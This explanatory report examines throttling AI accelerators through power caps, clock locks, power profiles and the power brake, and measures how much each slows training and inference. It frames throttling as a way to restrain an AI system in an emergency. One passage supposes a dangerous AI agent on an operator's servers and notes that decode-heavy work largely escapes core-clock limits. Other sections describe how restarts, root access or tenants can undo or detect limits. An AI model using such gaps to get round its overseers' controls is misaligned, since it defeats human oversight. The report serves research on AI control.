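# Throttling AI accelerators through power caps, clock limits and firmware controls

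## What sets an AI chip's speed, and what throttling means

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The best known are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs); Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job. Throttling an accelerator means making it run slower without switching it off. Data-centre operators routinely throttle their chips to stay within an electricity budget or keep the machines cool, and the chips also throttle themselves. Some researchers have proposed chips that would work only while someone kept renewing a signed usage licence. Whether any of these methods could hold back an AI system in an emergency depends first on fairly simple physics.

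### Clock, voltage and power

A processor works in steps, and its clock sets how many it takes each second. Halving the core clock therefore halves the number of steps the cores take each second. In *Benchmark-based Study of CPU/GPU Power-Related Features through JAX and TensorFlow*, Nana Tchakoute, Tadonki and colleagues (2025) ran an A100, NVIDIA's 2020 data-centre GPU, at core clocks from 1,410 megahertz (1.41 billion steps a second) down to 210 megahertz, while the memory clock stayed at 1,215 megahertz.

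Speed has a price in voltage. A transistor is a switch, and it has to finish switching before the next step begins. A higher supply voltage makes it switch faster, so a faster clock needs a higher voltage, as Apartsin and Aperstein explain in *The Joule Point* (2026), a study of the most energy-efficient speed for AI chips. Each switch also costs energy. Together these facts give the standard formula for dynamic power, the power that goes into switching:

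P = α · C · V² · f

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the voltage, and C is the circuit's capacitance, which determines how much charge each switch moves. The activity factor, α, is roughly the share of time that the circuit is at work. *EnergAIzer* (2026), a method for estimating GPU power, uses this form of the formula and counts static power separately. Static power comes from current that leaks through transistors even when they are idle, and from the circuit board's constant draw.

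Throttling appeals to anyone who pays for electricity because dynamic power depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the clock and voltage together cuts power by a larger percentage than speed. If an operator lowers the clock by 20%, and the lower clock allows a voltage 10% lower, dynamic power falls to 0.8 × 0.9², or about 65% of what it was.

Real chips follow this only over part of their range. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) points out that voltage has a hard lower limit. Once a chip reaches it, slowing the clock further saves power only in proportion. Near the top of the range, voltage climbs steeply, so the last few hundred megahertz add the most power. Apartsin and Aperstein fitted a curve to 173 sets of measurements, with a fixed amount of power plus a part that grows as speed raised to some exponent. The curve fitted well, but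 the typical exponent ranged from 1.4 on one GPU model to 8 on another. The exact figures are unreliable, since 8 was the highest value the fit allowed, but the wide spread means that no single rule relates power to speed on every chip. An order to "cut power by half" would slow some chips far more than others.

Every accelerator has a rated power, or thermal design power, which is the heat its cooling system must be able to remove in sustained use. It is 400 watts for the A100 and 700 for its successor, the H100. Heavy AI work would often push a chip past this limit. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes how, on NVIDIA's newer B200, rated at about 1,000 watts, firmware (low-level software on the device) then lowers the clock and voltage until the draw matches the limit. So a chip doing heavy AI work may well be throttling already. An operator who sets a power cap, a lower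 ceiling in watts, only reduces the power at which throttling begins.

For a chip at its ceiling, Liu and colleagues give a simple rule: the time a job takes is roughly the energy it needs divided by the cap. Halving the cap would double the time if the energy stayed the same, but two things change it. Lower voltage makes each operation cheaper, which softens the slowdown. The fixed draw pulls the other way, because the chip pays it for as long as the job runs. If D is the energy of the calculation itself and P₀ the fixed draw, then

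time = D / (cap − P₀)

If a chip has a fixed draw of 100 watts (an invented figure), lowering its cap from 400 watts to 200 cuts the power left for calculating from 300 watts to 100. If the voltage has no room to fall, the job then takes three times as long. The voltage usually can fall at first, so the first cuts in power slow the chip much less than deeper ones. Apartsin and Aperstein found that large GPUs capped at 43 to 46% of rated power took only about 1.2 times as long per request.

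### Waiting for arithmetic, waiting for memory

Some work runs almost as fast on a slower clock. In *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022), Horace He, an engineer on the PyTorch machine-learning software, compares a chip to a factory supplied by a distant warehouse. The factory stands for the compute cores, the warehouse for the memory, and the deliveries for the memory's bandwidth, the rate at which it can supply data. Work is compute-bound when the factory's machines never stop, so slowing them by a third cuts output by a third. When the machines spend most of the day waiting for deliveries, the work is memory-bound, and slowing them changes output very little.

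Language models do both kinds of work. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they answer a request (inference) in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every step.

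*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) measured both phases for Llama2-7B, a small model, on a single A100. Prefill peaked at over 16,000 tokens a second, while decode for a single request reached 73 to 84. Decode is slower because the chip has to read all the weights from memory for each token. The paper's hardware figures put the weights at 12.56 gibibytes and the memory bandwidth at 1.6 terabytes a second, so each read takes at least 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about 14 billion operations, would take about 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed. Halving the core clock would double the arithmetic time but leave the memory time unchanged.

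That calculation is for one user, but operators usually serve many at once. Batching requests lets several users share each memory read, which moves decode towards being compute-bound. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) puts the line between memory-bound and compute-bound work on NVIDIA's H200 at about 206 operations per byte fetched. Decode for a single user does about one useful operation per byte. However, the attention-based models tested in the paper became sensitive to the core clock when large batches were combined with long answers. Decode is usually memory-bound, but the exceptions include some of the heaviest commercial use.

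Training is mostly similar to prefill, because the model processes a lot of data in parallel and large matrix multiplications take up most of the time. But the chips in a training run must also regularly stop to exchange results. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) measured power use during training on A100s in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, a study from Microsoft's cloud business. Power reached or passed the rated level during calculation for two of three models, then dropped during the exchange, to 75% of rated power for one model and 20% for another. The core clock presumably matters less during those exchanges.

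A lower core clock should therefore slow training and prefill the most, and ordinary decode the least. A limit on the memory clock would slow decode instead, but Patel and colleagues note that NVIDIA's out-of-band interface, which bypasses the server's operating system, could set only the core clock.

### The layers of control, and who holds them

The user's own program is at the bottom. It doesn't normally set the clock, but it determines how much work the chip does per watt. Liu and colleagues rewrote the matrix multiplication central to AI models so that it moved less data, and on the B200 it ran about 5% faster than NVIDIA's own best version at the chip's normal power limit. Under a cap, a user can recover this small amount of speed without changing any settings.

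The next layer is the driver, the software through which the server's operating system controls the GPU. Commands sent through the driver are called in-band, and they can set both power caps and clock limits. A clock limit fixes or caps the chip's frequency, which in turn affects power use. Firmware below the driver makes the actual adjustments. Many NVIDIA chips contain a small GPU System Processor for this kind of management, and its firmware comes with the driver, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*.

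The out-of-band route bypasses the operating system and runs through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer inside the server that administrators can reach even when the main system has crashed. A fleet manager monitors the power draw of whole racks or rows and can send limits to many machines.

The last layer is a cryptographic key. Anyone who could replace a chip's firmware could remove the limits it contained. Signature checks are meant to prevent this by letting only the holder of the signing key decide what may run. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how, on NVIDIA's two recent generations, Hopper and Blackwell, a security processor starts from permanent memory and checks the signature on a first piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the management firmware. Slides from the Linux Plumbers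 Conference date NVIDIA's signed firmware to 2014 and note that the company didn't supply the firmware for changing clocks to nouveau, an open-source driver. As a result, people who used nouveau couldn't speed up their cards, though the cards worked.

Four parties matter here:

- The chip vendor designs the accelerator and signs its firmware.
- The operator runs the servers, and with them the BMCs and the fleet manager.
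- The tenant rents the servers. Cloud companies commonly hand a rented GPU straight through to the tenant's virtual machine, and Patel and colleagues point out that the driver goes with it. The tenant then has the in-band controls and the operator keeps only the out-of-band ones.
- A government holds none of these layers. It would have to give orders to an operator or a vendor, or require chips with a new layer in them.

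The operator and the tenant can be the same company, as when an AI developer owns its data centre. When they are separate companies, their interests differ. Apartsin and Aperstein observe that tenants pay by the hour and want full speed, while someone else pays for the electricity.

### Slower, off, or closed to requests

Throttling differs from shutting down an AI system or limiting requests to it. A shutdown erases what the chip held in memory, sends a training run back to its last saved copy, and stops every service on the machine. A throttled chip keeps its data and finishes the same calculation later. An AI company can limit requests by refusing or delaying queries in the software between its users and the model. This requires no change to any chip, but it doesn't affect training runs or internal jobs that call the model directly, because they don't pass through that software. Throttling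 a chip slows everything running on it, whether harmful or harmless.

The main reason to slow chips rather than stop them is that alarms are uncertain. Suppose an operator sees signs that an AI agent on its servers is doing something dangerous, but can't yet tell which jobs belong to it. Managers will hesitate to switch off a fleet that thousands of customers rely on. They might slow it sooner, because that does less harm if the alarm is false. Slowing also gives them more time to respond, since an hour's work takes four hours at a quarter of the speed if the chip's speed was the limiting factor. But the agent can still act on a slowed system, and it may not slow by much, because it writes its commands in decode, the phase that a lower core clock tends to slow least.

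Engineers built today's limits to manage electricity. Patel and colleagues wanted to fit 30% more servers under an existing power supply, and they planned for an electrical emergency in which servers must reduce their power draw within 10 seconds because of the backup power equipment. The computing centre where Ma and colleagues work limits its H200s to 600 watts instead of 700. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) comes from AI governance, but it applies the power formula to monitoring, specifically to how far a chip's power draw can reveal hidden computation.

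Energy engineers want a limit that saves a lot of power and barely reduces speed. Ma and colleagues report clock limits that cut decode energy by up to 32% and throughput by less than 1%, which makes them nearly worthless as a restraint. Someone who wants to slow an AI system down needs to know how much a given limit slows the work that worries them and how quickly it can be extended from one chip to a whole fleet. They also need to know who can give the command, and who can undo it when tenant, operator and vendor each control a different layer.

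## Power caps, clock limits and the power brake on one chip

An administrator can set most of these limits on an NVIDIA data-centre GPU with a single command in nvidia-smi, a program that comes with NVIDIA's driver. The driver also includes NVML, a programming library that gives other software the same controls. Any user can read a chip's power, clocks and temperature, but changing a limit generally requires root rights, which are full administrator rights on a Linux machine. A user without them gets a "no permission" error, according to *Device Commands*, the part of NVIDIA's NVML reference that covers changes to a device.

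### The power cap as a feedback loop

To cap a chip at 300 watts, an administrator runs `nvidia-smi -pl 300`. The driver rejects any value outside the chip's allowed range. If it accepts the value, the chip's control loop uses 300 watts as its new limit, lowering the clock when the power draw is too high. The loop can raise the clock again when the job reaches a less demanding stage.

Two jobs under the same cap can therefore run at different clocks, and a job that never draws 300 watts runs as though the cap weren't there. While the loop is holding the clock down, nvidia-smi shows the "SW Power Cap" flag as active. A chip working hard at its normal rated power also shows this flag, so it doesn't prove that anyone has lowered the limit. To find out, a user has to compare the current limit with the default limit, which nvidia-smi also lists.

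The limit in force may differ from the one the administrator typed. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping* lists three sources of power limits:

- The VBIOS, firmware stored on the GPU board, sets the highest possible value.
- nvidia-smi sets a limit in-band.
- A channel called SMBPBI sets a limit out-of-band.

The GPU applies the lowest power cap set on it, so someone with root rights on the server can tighten an out-of-band cap but can't loosen it through nvidia-smi.

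In June 2025, a user of Grace Hopper, an NVIDIA module that joins a processor and a GPU, reported something similar in *Cannot set GraceHopper PowerCap over 700W*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The user's readout showed default and maximum GPU limits of 900 watts but a current limit of 700, which the user could lower with nvidia-smi but not raise. Either a 700-watt limit from another source or a firmware fault would explain this. On modules like this one, the administrator also chooses whether a cap covers the GPU alone or the processor as well.

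### How low a cap can go

The lowest cap the driver accepts matters most to anyone who wants to slow a chip a lot, and it varies widely. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi doesn't list it by model, but the driver reports it for each installed chip as "Min Power Limit". The figures below come from NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 PCIe, the plug-in card version of the H100, and from two readouts that users posted on the forum, one in the Grace Hopper thread and one in *Power consumption of GPUs does not go above 100W*.

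| GPU | Lowest cap | Highest cap | Lowest as share of highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (SXM module, 40 GB) | 100 W | 400 W | 25% |
| H100 PCIe card | 200 W | 350 W | 57% |
| Grace Hopper GPU | 100 W | 900 W | 11% |

These shares vary too much to predict the lowest power cap allowed on the 700-watt H100 or the 1,000-watt B200, but an operator who owns either chip can read it from the driver in seconds. Published power ratings are a poor substitute. NVIDIA rates the server edition of its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card at 400 to 600 watts, but that range doesn't show whether the driver would accept a cap below 400 watts.

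Figures for the A100 give a rough idea of how much a cap at the floor could slow a chip. One GPU in the forum readout drew 48 watts with no job running. If its fixed draw stayed at that level under load, cutting the cap from 400 watts to 100 would leave 52 watts for calculating instead of 352. A job that kept the chip fully busy would then take nearly seven times as long. Lower voltage would reduce the slowdown and a higher fixed draw under load would increase it, but the chip would still do useful work in either case.

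Server makers may offer a narrower choice. Lenovo's *GPU power capping settings (trained technician only)* lists caps of 700, 600 and 500 watts for a server with four GPUs. A technician sets the cap out-of-band, and all four GPUs get the same value. The caps are meant to fit more servers into one enclosure, which holds four trays at 700 watts per GPU and six at 500. The lowest cap is 71% of a GPU's full power.

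A cap can also cover a whole server. NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a guide to out-of-band commands, gives an example of a server whose total limit can be set from 2,500 to 10,200 watts, with a separate limit of 5,600 watts for its GPUs. The total includes processors and other parts, so the GPUs would get only part of a 2,500-watt limit.

AMD's Linux driver offers the same kind of power cap and also lists the minimum and maximum cap the chip allows. NVIDIA's numbers don't apply to AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs, which have their own firmware and limits.

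### Clock limits

The command `nvidia-smi -lgc 600,600` locks the core clock at 600 megahertz, or at the nearest speed the chip supports. The two numbers are the minimum and maximum, so an administrator can also set a range. The command works on every NVIDIA data-centre generation since Volta (2017), and `nvidia-smi -rgc` removes the lock.

A clock lock is more dependable than a power cap for slowing a chip by a known amount. A 600-megahertz lock holds an A100 to 43% of its top clock of 1,410 megahertz, however much power the job draws. The power cap and thermal limits can still pull the clock below 600. When several limits apply at once, the chip runs at the lowest clock that any one of them allows, so their effects don't multiply.

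nvidia-smi can list the clock speeds that a chip supports, and the bottom of that list is the floor for a lock. Nana Tchakoute and colleagues ran their A100 as low as 210 megahertz, 15% of its top speed. At that clock, compute-bound work would take 6.7 times as long, close to the estimate for the lowest power cap. The floor seems to be partly a choice by NVIDIA. The idle GPU in the forum readout was running at 52 megahertz, and NVIDIA's manual notes that a chip's clock can fall below the lowest value software can set.

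The memory clock has its own lock, `nvidia-smi -lmc`, which would be better for slowing decode. This command doesn't work on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, where the administrator has to use a deferred version that takes effect only when the GPU next initialises. That normally requires unloading and reloading the driver, which means stopping the jobs on the chip first. On these GPUs, nvidia-smi can therefore slow a running job's arithmetic but not its memory.

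Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, adds another control that lets an administrator subtract a set number of megahertz from the curve linking the chip's voltage to its frequency. The allowed range again depends on the GPU.

### What a restart undoes

Ordinary limits set through nvidia-smi do not survive a reboot. A power cap also disappears when the driver unloads, and clock locks return to their defaults when the driver reloads.

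This can happen unintentionally. On Linux, the driver normally unloads once no program is using the GPU, so a cap that an administrator sets between two jobs could be gone before the second one starts. NVIDIA's persistence mode prevents this by keeping the driver loaded when the GPU is idle. But persistence mode turns off at every reboot, so an operator who wants a lasting cap needs a script that turns it on and sets the cap again each time the server starts.

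Root users can also use an NVML command to open certain restricted functions to ordinary users, and that permission lasts until the driver unloads. Anyone who relies on these limits as a restraint therefore has to control who has root access to the server and who can restart it.

### Power profiles on Blackwell

Tuning each control separately takes skill, so NVIDIA introduced power profiles with its Blackwell GPUs. A profile is a group of settings that NVIDIA's engineers tuned for one kind of work. The administrator requests a profile by number, and the system adjusts several controls together. NVIDIA's *Power and Thermals* lists the power limit, core clock and memory clock among the controls adjusted on the GB200 NVL72, the company's rack-scale Blackwell system.

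Narayanaswamy, Patel, Karlin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) describe the design in *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*. The first release had four profiles, two for training and two for inference. In each pair, "Max-Q" saves energy and "Max-P" is tuned for the highest speed within the rated power. Profiles can also adjust the links between GPUs and the connections inside the chip. Users can reach some of the underlying controls only through a profile, because NVIDIA withholds direct access for security or commercial reasons.

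An administrator can request several profiles at once. If two of them conflict, the system applies only the one with the higher priority. If they are compatible but set the same control to different values, the system uses the higher-priority profile's value for that control. nvidia-smi lists requested and enforced profiles separately, so an administrator can check whether a requested profile took effect. NVIDIA's own accounts differ on where the system resolves these requests. Narayanaswamy and colleagues place it in the driver, while NVIDIA's *Workload Power Profiles Settings* places it in the GPU's firmware.

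Power profiles do little to slow a chip. In NVIDIA's tests on the B200, the Max-Q profile reduced the performance of AI models by only 2 to 3%. Lowering the core clock alone reduced performance by 10% and saved the same amount of power or less. A plain clock limit is therefore the better way to slow a chip.

The permissions are also looser. Requesting a profile requires either root rights or a permission called the WPPS capability, according to NVIDIA's *Power Profile Information*. Narayanaswamy and colleagues expect operators to set profiles out-of-band and tenants to choose them in-band when they submit a job. Both requests go to the same driver. The paper describes priorities for profiles but not for the people requesting them, so it is unclear whether a tenant's choice could displace an operator's.

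### Heat and the power brake

When the chip or its memory exceeds its maximum operating temperature, software also lowers the clock until the temperature drops. If this isn't enough, the hardware cuts the core clock by half or more. At a still higher temperature, the GPU shuts down. Newer chips report their temperature as the number of degrees left before the operating limit.

On some GPUs, an administrator can set a target temperature for the chip to maintain under load. A low target would slow the chip, but it would be a clumsy way to throttle it because the amount of slowdown would depend on the cooling system and the room temperature.

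The power brake is an electrical signal that another part of the server, such as the power supply, sends to the GPU. When the signal arrives, the GPU cuts its core clock by a factor of two or more. The brake has no target in watts and does not adjust gradually, so it suits an electrical emergency in which the server has to cut its power draw at once.

NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* says only that the brake cuts the core clock by a factor of "2 or more", so an operator would have to measure how much a particular server slows. Memory-bound work may lose much less than half its speed because the brake acts on the core clock. nvidia-smi can report that the brake is on, but its manual has no command to apply or release it, so anyone who wants to use it needs access to the server's power and management hardware.

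### Finding out why a chip is slow

All these mechanisms have the same visible result, a lower clock, but the status flags distinguish most of them. NVIDIA used to call these flags throttle reasons and now calls them clock event reasons.

| Flag | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SW Power Cap | Power draw has reached the limit in force | Clock falls as far as needed |
| SW Thermal Slowdown | GPU or memory is above its maximum operating temperature | Clock falls as far as needed |
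| HW Thermal Slowdown | Temperature is too high | Core clock falls by half or more |
| HW Power Brake Slowdown | An external signal is on | Core clock falls by half or more |
| HW Slowdown | Either hardware slowdown above, or fast protection against excessive draw | Core clock falls by half or more |
| Sync Boost | Another GPU in the same group is slower | Clock matches the slowest GPU in the group |

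The last row has a side effect when administrators group GPUs to run at one common speed, because slowing one GPU then slows them all.

NVIDIA's list of flags has none specifically for a clock lock, so someone who suspects one can compare the current clock with the maximum while the chip is busy. The "HW Slowdown" flag can also appear briefly during an ordinary change of clock. For such cases, the driver counts, in microseconds, how long power capping, heat and the power brake have each held the clock down. With these counters, an operator can check that a throttle stayed on overnight and a tenant can detect that the chip was throttled.

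Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article last revised in April 2025, reports that some customers with XE8640 servers found their H100 GPUs performing poorly. In the log Dell published, "HW Slowdown" and "HW Power Brake Slowdown" were active and every other flag was inactive. That ruled out overheating and an ordinary power cap, and meant that something outside the GPUs was keeping the power brake on.

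Dell doesn't name the cause, but the fix suggests the problem was in the server itself. The fix was new firmware for the BIOS, a programmable logic chip, and iDRAC, Dell's BMC. After the update, the brake flag was inactive, and each GPU drew about 700 watts in a stress test, the H100's full rated power. The brake had slowed the GPUs without stopping them, and the customers noticed only poor performance until someone read the flags.

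## How much these limits slow AI training and inference

Ma and colleagues found in May 2026 that lowering an H200's power limit by 60%, to 280 watts, cut throughput (the number of tokens produced per second) by up to 44% when the chip generated long answers for many users at once. The same cap made almost no difference when the chip served a single user. The slowdown depends on how much of the job's time scales with the core clock speed, and on whether the cap is low enough to reduce that speed at all.

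### A formula for the slowdown

Suppose a job normally runs at clock f₀, and a share p of its time scales with the clock. The chip spends the rest waiting for memory, for other chips or for the server's processor. If an operator lowers the clock to f, then

relative time = p · (f₀/f) + (1 − p)

Throughput is one divided by the relative time. With p = 0.1, which might describe decode, halving the clock makes the job take 1.1 times as long and reduces throughput by 9%. With p = 0.9, which is closer to prefill or training, the job takes 1.9 times as long and throughput falls by 47%. The table shows how much throughput remains at lower clocks. The last column is for the lowest clock at which Nana Tchakoute and colleagues ran their A100.

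| Share of time that scales with the clock | Half the clock | A quarter | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 91% | 77% | 64% |
| p = 0.5 | 67% | 40% | 26% |
| p = 0.9 | 53% | 27% | 16% |

Halving throughput at p = 0.1 would require cutting the clock 11-fold, to 128 megahertz on an A100. This is well below the 210 megahertz in the last column.

The effect of a power cap is harder to predict than that of a clock lock, because the operator doesn't choose f directly. The operator only needs to know p to predict the effect of a clock lock, but for a cap also needs to know the job's natural draw (the power it would use without a cap) and how far the clock must fall to meet the limit.

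The formula also wrongly treats calculating and waiting for data as happening one after the other, which matters for deep cuts. On a real chip they overlap, because the cores can work on one block of data while the next is on its way. As the clock falls, the extra calculating time at first fits inside the waiting time and barely slows decode. Once calculation takes longer than the wait, decode becomes compute-bound, and its speed falls in proportion to the clock.

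*Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), a modelling study, puts this change between 400 and 600 megahertz for the design it examines. Lowering the clock from 400 to 200 megahertz would then double decode time. With p = 0.1 and a normal clock of 1,400 megahertz, the formula predicts an increase of only 28%.

Very low clocks slow work more than the formula predicts for a second reason. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) points out that on NVIDIA's GPUs, the core clock also drives the caches, the small stores of data between the cores and the main memory. A slow enough core clock can therefore slow memory traffic too. The formula is a fair guide to moderate cuts, but an operator who wants a deep cut has to measure the slowdown.

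### What power caps do to decode

Ma and colleagues ran five models on a single H200 using vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They tried five power caps from 280 to 700 watts, with 1 to 32 requests at a time and answers of about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

For a single request of up to 32,000 tokens, or for batches with answers of about 1,000 tokens, the chip drew between 147 and 292 watts, and throughput changed by less than 3% across the whole range of caps. In the single-request tests with short answers, the core clock usually stayed at about 1,830 megahertz even under the 280-watt cap, because the chip was already drawing less than 280 watts.

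The 280-watt cap cut throughput by up to 44%, but only for large batches with long answers. A model with ordinary attention stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache and reads them back for each new token. In a batch of 32 long answers, the work in each step grew as the answers got longer, and the chip's power draw approached its 700-watt rating. One of the five models replaces most of its attention layers with a fixed-size memory, and it kept its speed even in this test.

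These results probably make decode look harder to slow than it is on a commercial server. The models had only about 4 billion parameters each, and each ran on a single GPU. The researchers also ran vLLM in eager mode, in which the server's processor launches each small GPU program separately and the GPU sits idle in between. In the tests with short answers, the GPU was running a program less than half of the time, so a slower clock could stretch each program into the idle gap after it without delaying the next token. vLLM can instead replay a recorded sequence of launches, which closes the gaps. Ma and colleagues expect that to raise the GPU's power draw and change its response to both kinds of limit.

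In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (September 2026) found a much sharper effect. They split a 27-billion-parameter model across two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server cards and gave it mathematics problems one at a time. The model produced about 48 tokens a second with each card capped at 600, 500 or 400 watts, but only about 15 at 300 watts, a 3.1-fold drop.

The two studies differ mainly in how their caps compared with the power the cards would otherwise draw. Each Blackwell card drew about 420 watts when no cap limited it, so a 300-watt cap cut its power by more than a quarter. The H200's lowest cap was above its draw in nearly all the tests where throughput held steady.

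A likely reason for the steep drop on Blackwell is that memory keeps drawing about as much power under a cap. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, capped H100s and H200s at 200 to 700 watts while running a benchmark that mostly moves data. The memory clock never changed, so the power cut had to come from the cores. The H200's memory alone drew about 220 watts. At caps of 300 watts and below, the H200 lost memory bandwidth, and its core clock fell as low as 345 megahertz, the lowest it supports. It couldn't stay within a 200-watt cap and drew about 250 watts.

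The H100 has the same rated power and peak arithmetic speed, but its slower memory drew only about 125 watts and kept its full bandwidth even at 200 watts. An order to cap every chip at 200 watts would therefore slow memory-bound work on the other model but not on the H100. The same explanation is only a guess for the sweep by Luo and colleagues, because they don't report clocks and their cards use a different type of memory.

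In their second test, they sent the server four requests a second, and the 300-watt cap reduced the energy used per token by about 4% compared with 400 watts. Energy per token could not have fallen if throughput had dropped by two-thirds, and their power figures imply a loss of very roughly 10 to 15%. The server had some spare capacity at that load, which may explain part of the difference between the tests. The study covered only one server and one model, so it can't show how common such large losses are, but it does show that the same cap on the same card can slow one kind of traffic severely and another only mildly.

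Luo and colleagues also ran a coding agent, a model that alternates between generating text and using software tools. The two GPUs drew a combined 800 watts or so while the model generated text and about 150 while the tools ran. Nearly half of the tool calls were shell commands, which often started tests on the server's CPUs. Throttling the GPUs doesn't slow that work. If tools took half of an agent's time (a hypothetical figure), making the model three times slower would only double the length of the task.

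### The dispute over caps and clock locks

Engineers disagree about whether clock locks or power caps are better for decode. Ma and colleagues recommend clock locks, as Patel and colleagues had earlier, arguing that a cap reacts too late to the power spikes of prefill. Kim, Yoo and colleagues favored power caps in *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (September 2026). All three groups judge a limit by how much electricity it saves relative to how much it reduces speed.

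Kim and colleagues used a server with eight B200s and gave prefill and decode separate GPUs. The decode GPUs then had a steady draw without prefill spikes. Their main comparison used a mixture-of-experts model with 480 billion parameters, which activates only some of its many sub-networks for each token. These were the results for chat traffic:

| Limit on the decode GPUs | Throughput | Decode power | Tokens per joule |
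|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated power cap | −12% | −20% | +18.8% |
| Mild clock lock | −3% | −5% | +15.4% |
| Deep clock lock | −33% | −37% | +8.8% |

The prefill GPUs ran under the same clock limit in all three cases, and the last column includes the savings from that limit. The power cap saved the most energy. Kim and colleagues argue that a chip under a power cap can keep adjusting its clock to suit the workload, whereas a clock lock holds it at one speed.

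They attribute the disagreement with Ma and colleagues to where each team set its caps. Their own caps were at about 80 to 85% of the uncapped power draw, so they took effect, while most of Ma and colleagues' H200 caps never did. This explanation seems at least partly right. In the one H200 test where the cap did take effect, with large batches and long answers, Ma and colleagues also found that the best cap used about as little energy as the best clock lock.

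The evidence for caps is still limited. Kim and colleagues work for Xenoscube, which has a commercial version of the controller they tested. They compared the cap only with fixed clock locks, not with software that keeps adjusting the clock. In a separate trial on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the cap improved efficiency by only about a fifth as much.

The same data suggest that a clock lock is better than a power cap for slowing a system down. A cap can reduce throughput sharply, but the point at which throughput starts to fall is hard to locate. With a smaller, 235-billion-parameter model, throughput stayed flat down to about 430 watts and was 36% lower at 350. When Kim and colleagues ran an early version of their automatic calibration 30 times on the same system, 21 runs produced a cap between 460 and 500 watts, while others produced values as high as 808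 or no cap at all.

A cap's effect also depends on the traffic. On chat traffic, the decode cap limited the chip's speed 94 to 99% of the time. With the same settings, it did so only 13 to 24% of the time on heavy traffic from simulated AI agents, which pause between turns. An operator using the cap to restrain an agent would find it inactive most of the time.

A clock lock avoids this problem, though it doesn't always slow decode much either. When Ma and colleagues locked the H200 at 780 megahertz, 39% of its top setting, throughput usually fell by around 1% or less for answers of about 1,000 tokens. At 390 megahertz, the models with ordinary attention began to slow even for a single user. With at least 16 requests at a time and 16,000-token answers, these models needed 1,590 megahertz to stay within 5% of full speed. A single lock across a fleet would therefore slow the busiest servers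 first.

A mild clock limit can make a chip faster. On AMD's MI300X, prefill runs close to the rated power of 750 watts and often exceeds it for a few milliseconds, and the chip then cuts its own clock. In *PACER*, Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026) steadied the chip with clock limits and changes to how its hardware handles these overshoots, which improved performance by 3 to 12%. A clock limit meant to restrain AI work has to be set well below the levels engineers choose for efficiency.

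### Why the memory clock matters

Memory bandwidth usually limits decode speed, so lowering the memory clock would usually slow decode more than lowering the core clock by the same proportion. If reading memory took 90% of decode time and bandwidth fell in step with the memory clock, applying the earlier formula to the memory clock suggests that halving it would reduce throughput by 47%. Halving the core clock instead would reduce throughput by about 9%. Both figures are estimates. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, a new memory clock takes effect only after the GPU reinitialises.

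In the vLLM forum post *SM120 (RTX PRO 4000)*, a user reports that two small Blackwell workstation cards came back from a reboot stuck at 180 megahertz for the cores and 405 megahertz for the memory. A model with 4 billion parameters ran at 36 tokens a second, then at 234 after the user locked the core clock high. While the cards were slow, the server still accepted requests and returned answers, and its logs showed no warning. This is one person's account of a fault, and it doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from each clock.

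### Training under a power cap

These limits affect training more consistently than decode, because training spends more of its time on calculation. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 training runs on H200s with power caps from 200 to 700 watts. The runs covered four language models with about 20 to 70 billion parameters and used 8, 16 or 32 GPUs.

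For each job, the researchers divided the percentage drop in power by the percentage drop in throughput and averaged the result over the caps. They call this the power flexibility index. The index ranged from 1.10 to 2.67, and a value above 1 means that, on average, throughput fell by a smaller percentage than power.

The index gives a rough estimate of how much throughput a job loses when its power is cut. The median for dense models was 1.27, so a 30% power cut would reduce throughput by about 24%. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1.43 when trained from scratch and 2.10 when fine-tuned, which means adjusting an already trained model. The same cut would reduce throughput by about 14% for the fine-tuning jobs. Because the index averages over shallow and deep caps, estimates based on it probably overstate the loss from a small cut and understate the loss from a large one.

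As in inference, the caps lowered the core clock and left the memory clock essentially unchanged, so the jobs that used memory most heavily lost the least speed. Colangelo and colleagues at Emerald AI, a company that helps data centres adjust their electricity use to the needs of the grid, propose giving the deepest cuts to the jobs that tolerate them best. In a simulation with 30% less power, this recovered 63% of the difference in throughput between an even split and a perfect allocation. An operator trying to hold back a training run would have to resist this kind of optimisation, because it is designed to protect the work that a cap would slow most.

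Communication between chips also weakens the link between power and speed. In *PALS* (2026), Hankendi, Yu and colleagues served three mixture-of-experts models on A100s under different power caps. Mixtral, which spent most of its time calculating, kept benefiting from more power. The other two spent much of their time passing data between GPUs and were most efficient at 200 watts, half the A100's rated power. Very low caps can still cause large slowdowns when a chip calculates and communicates at once, because both draw on the same power budget. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) reports slowdowns of up to 100% from this overlap on four A100s capped at 100 watts.

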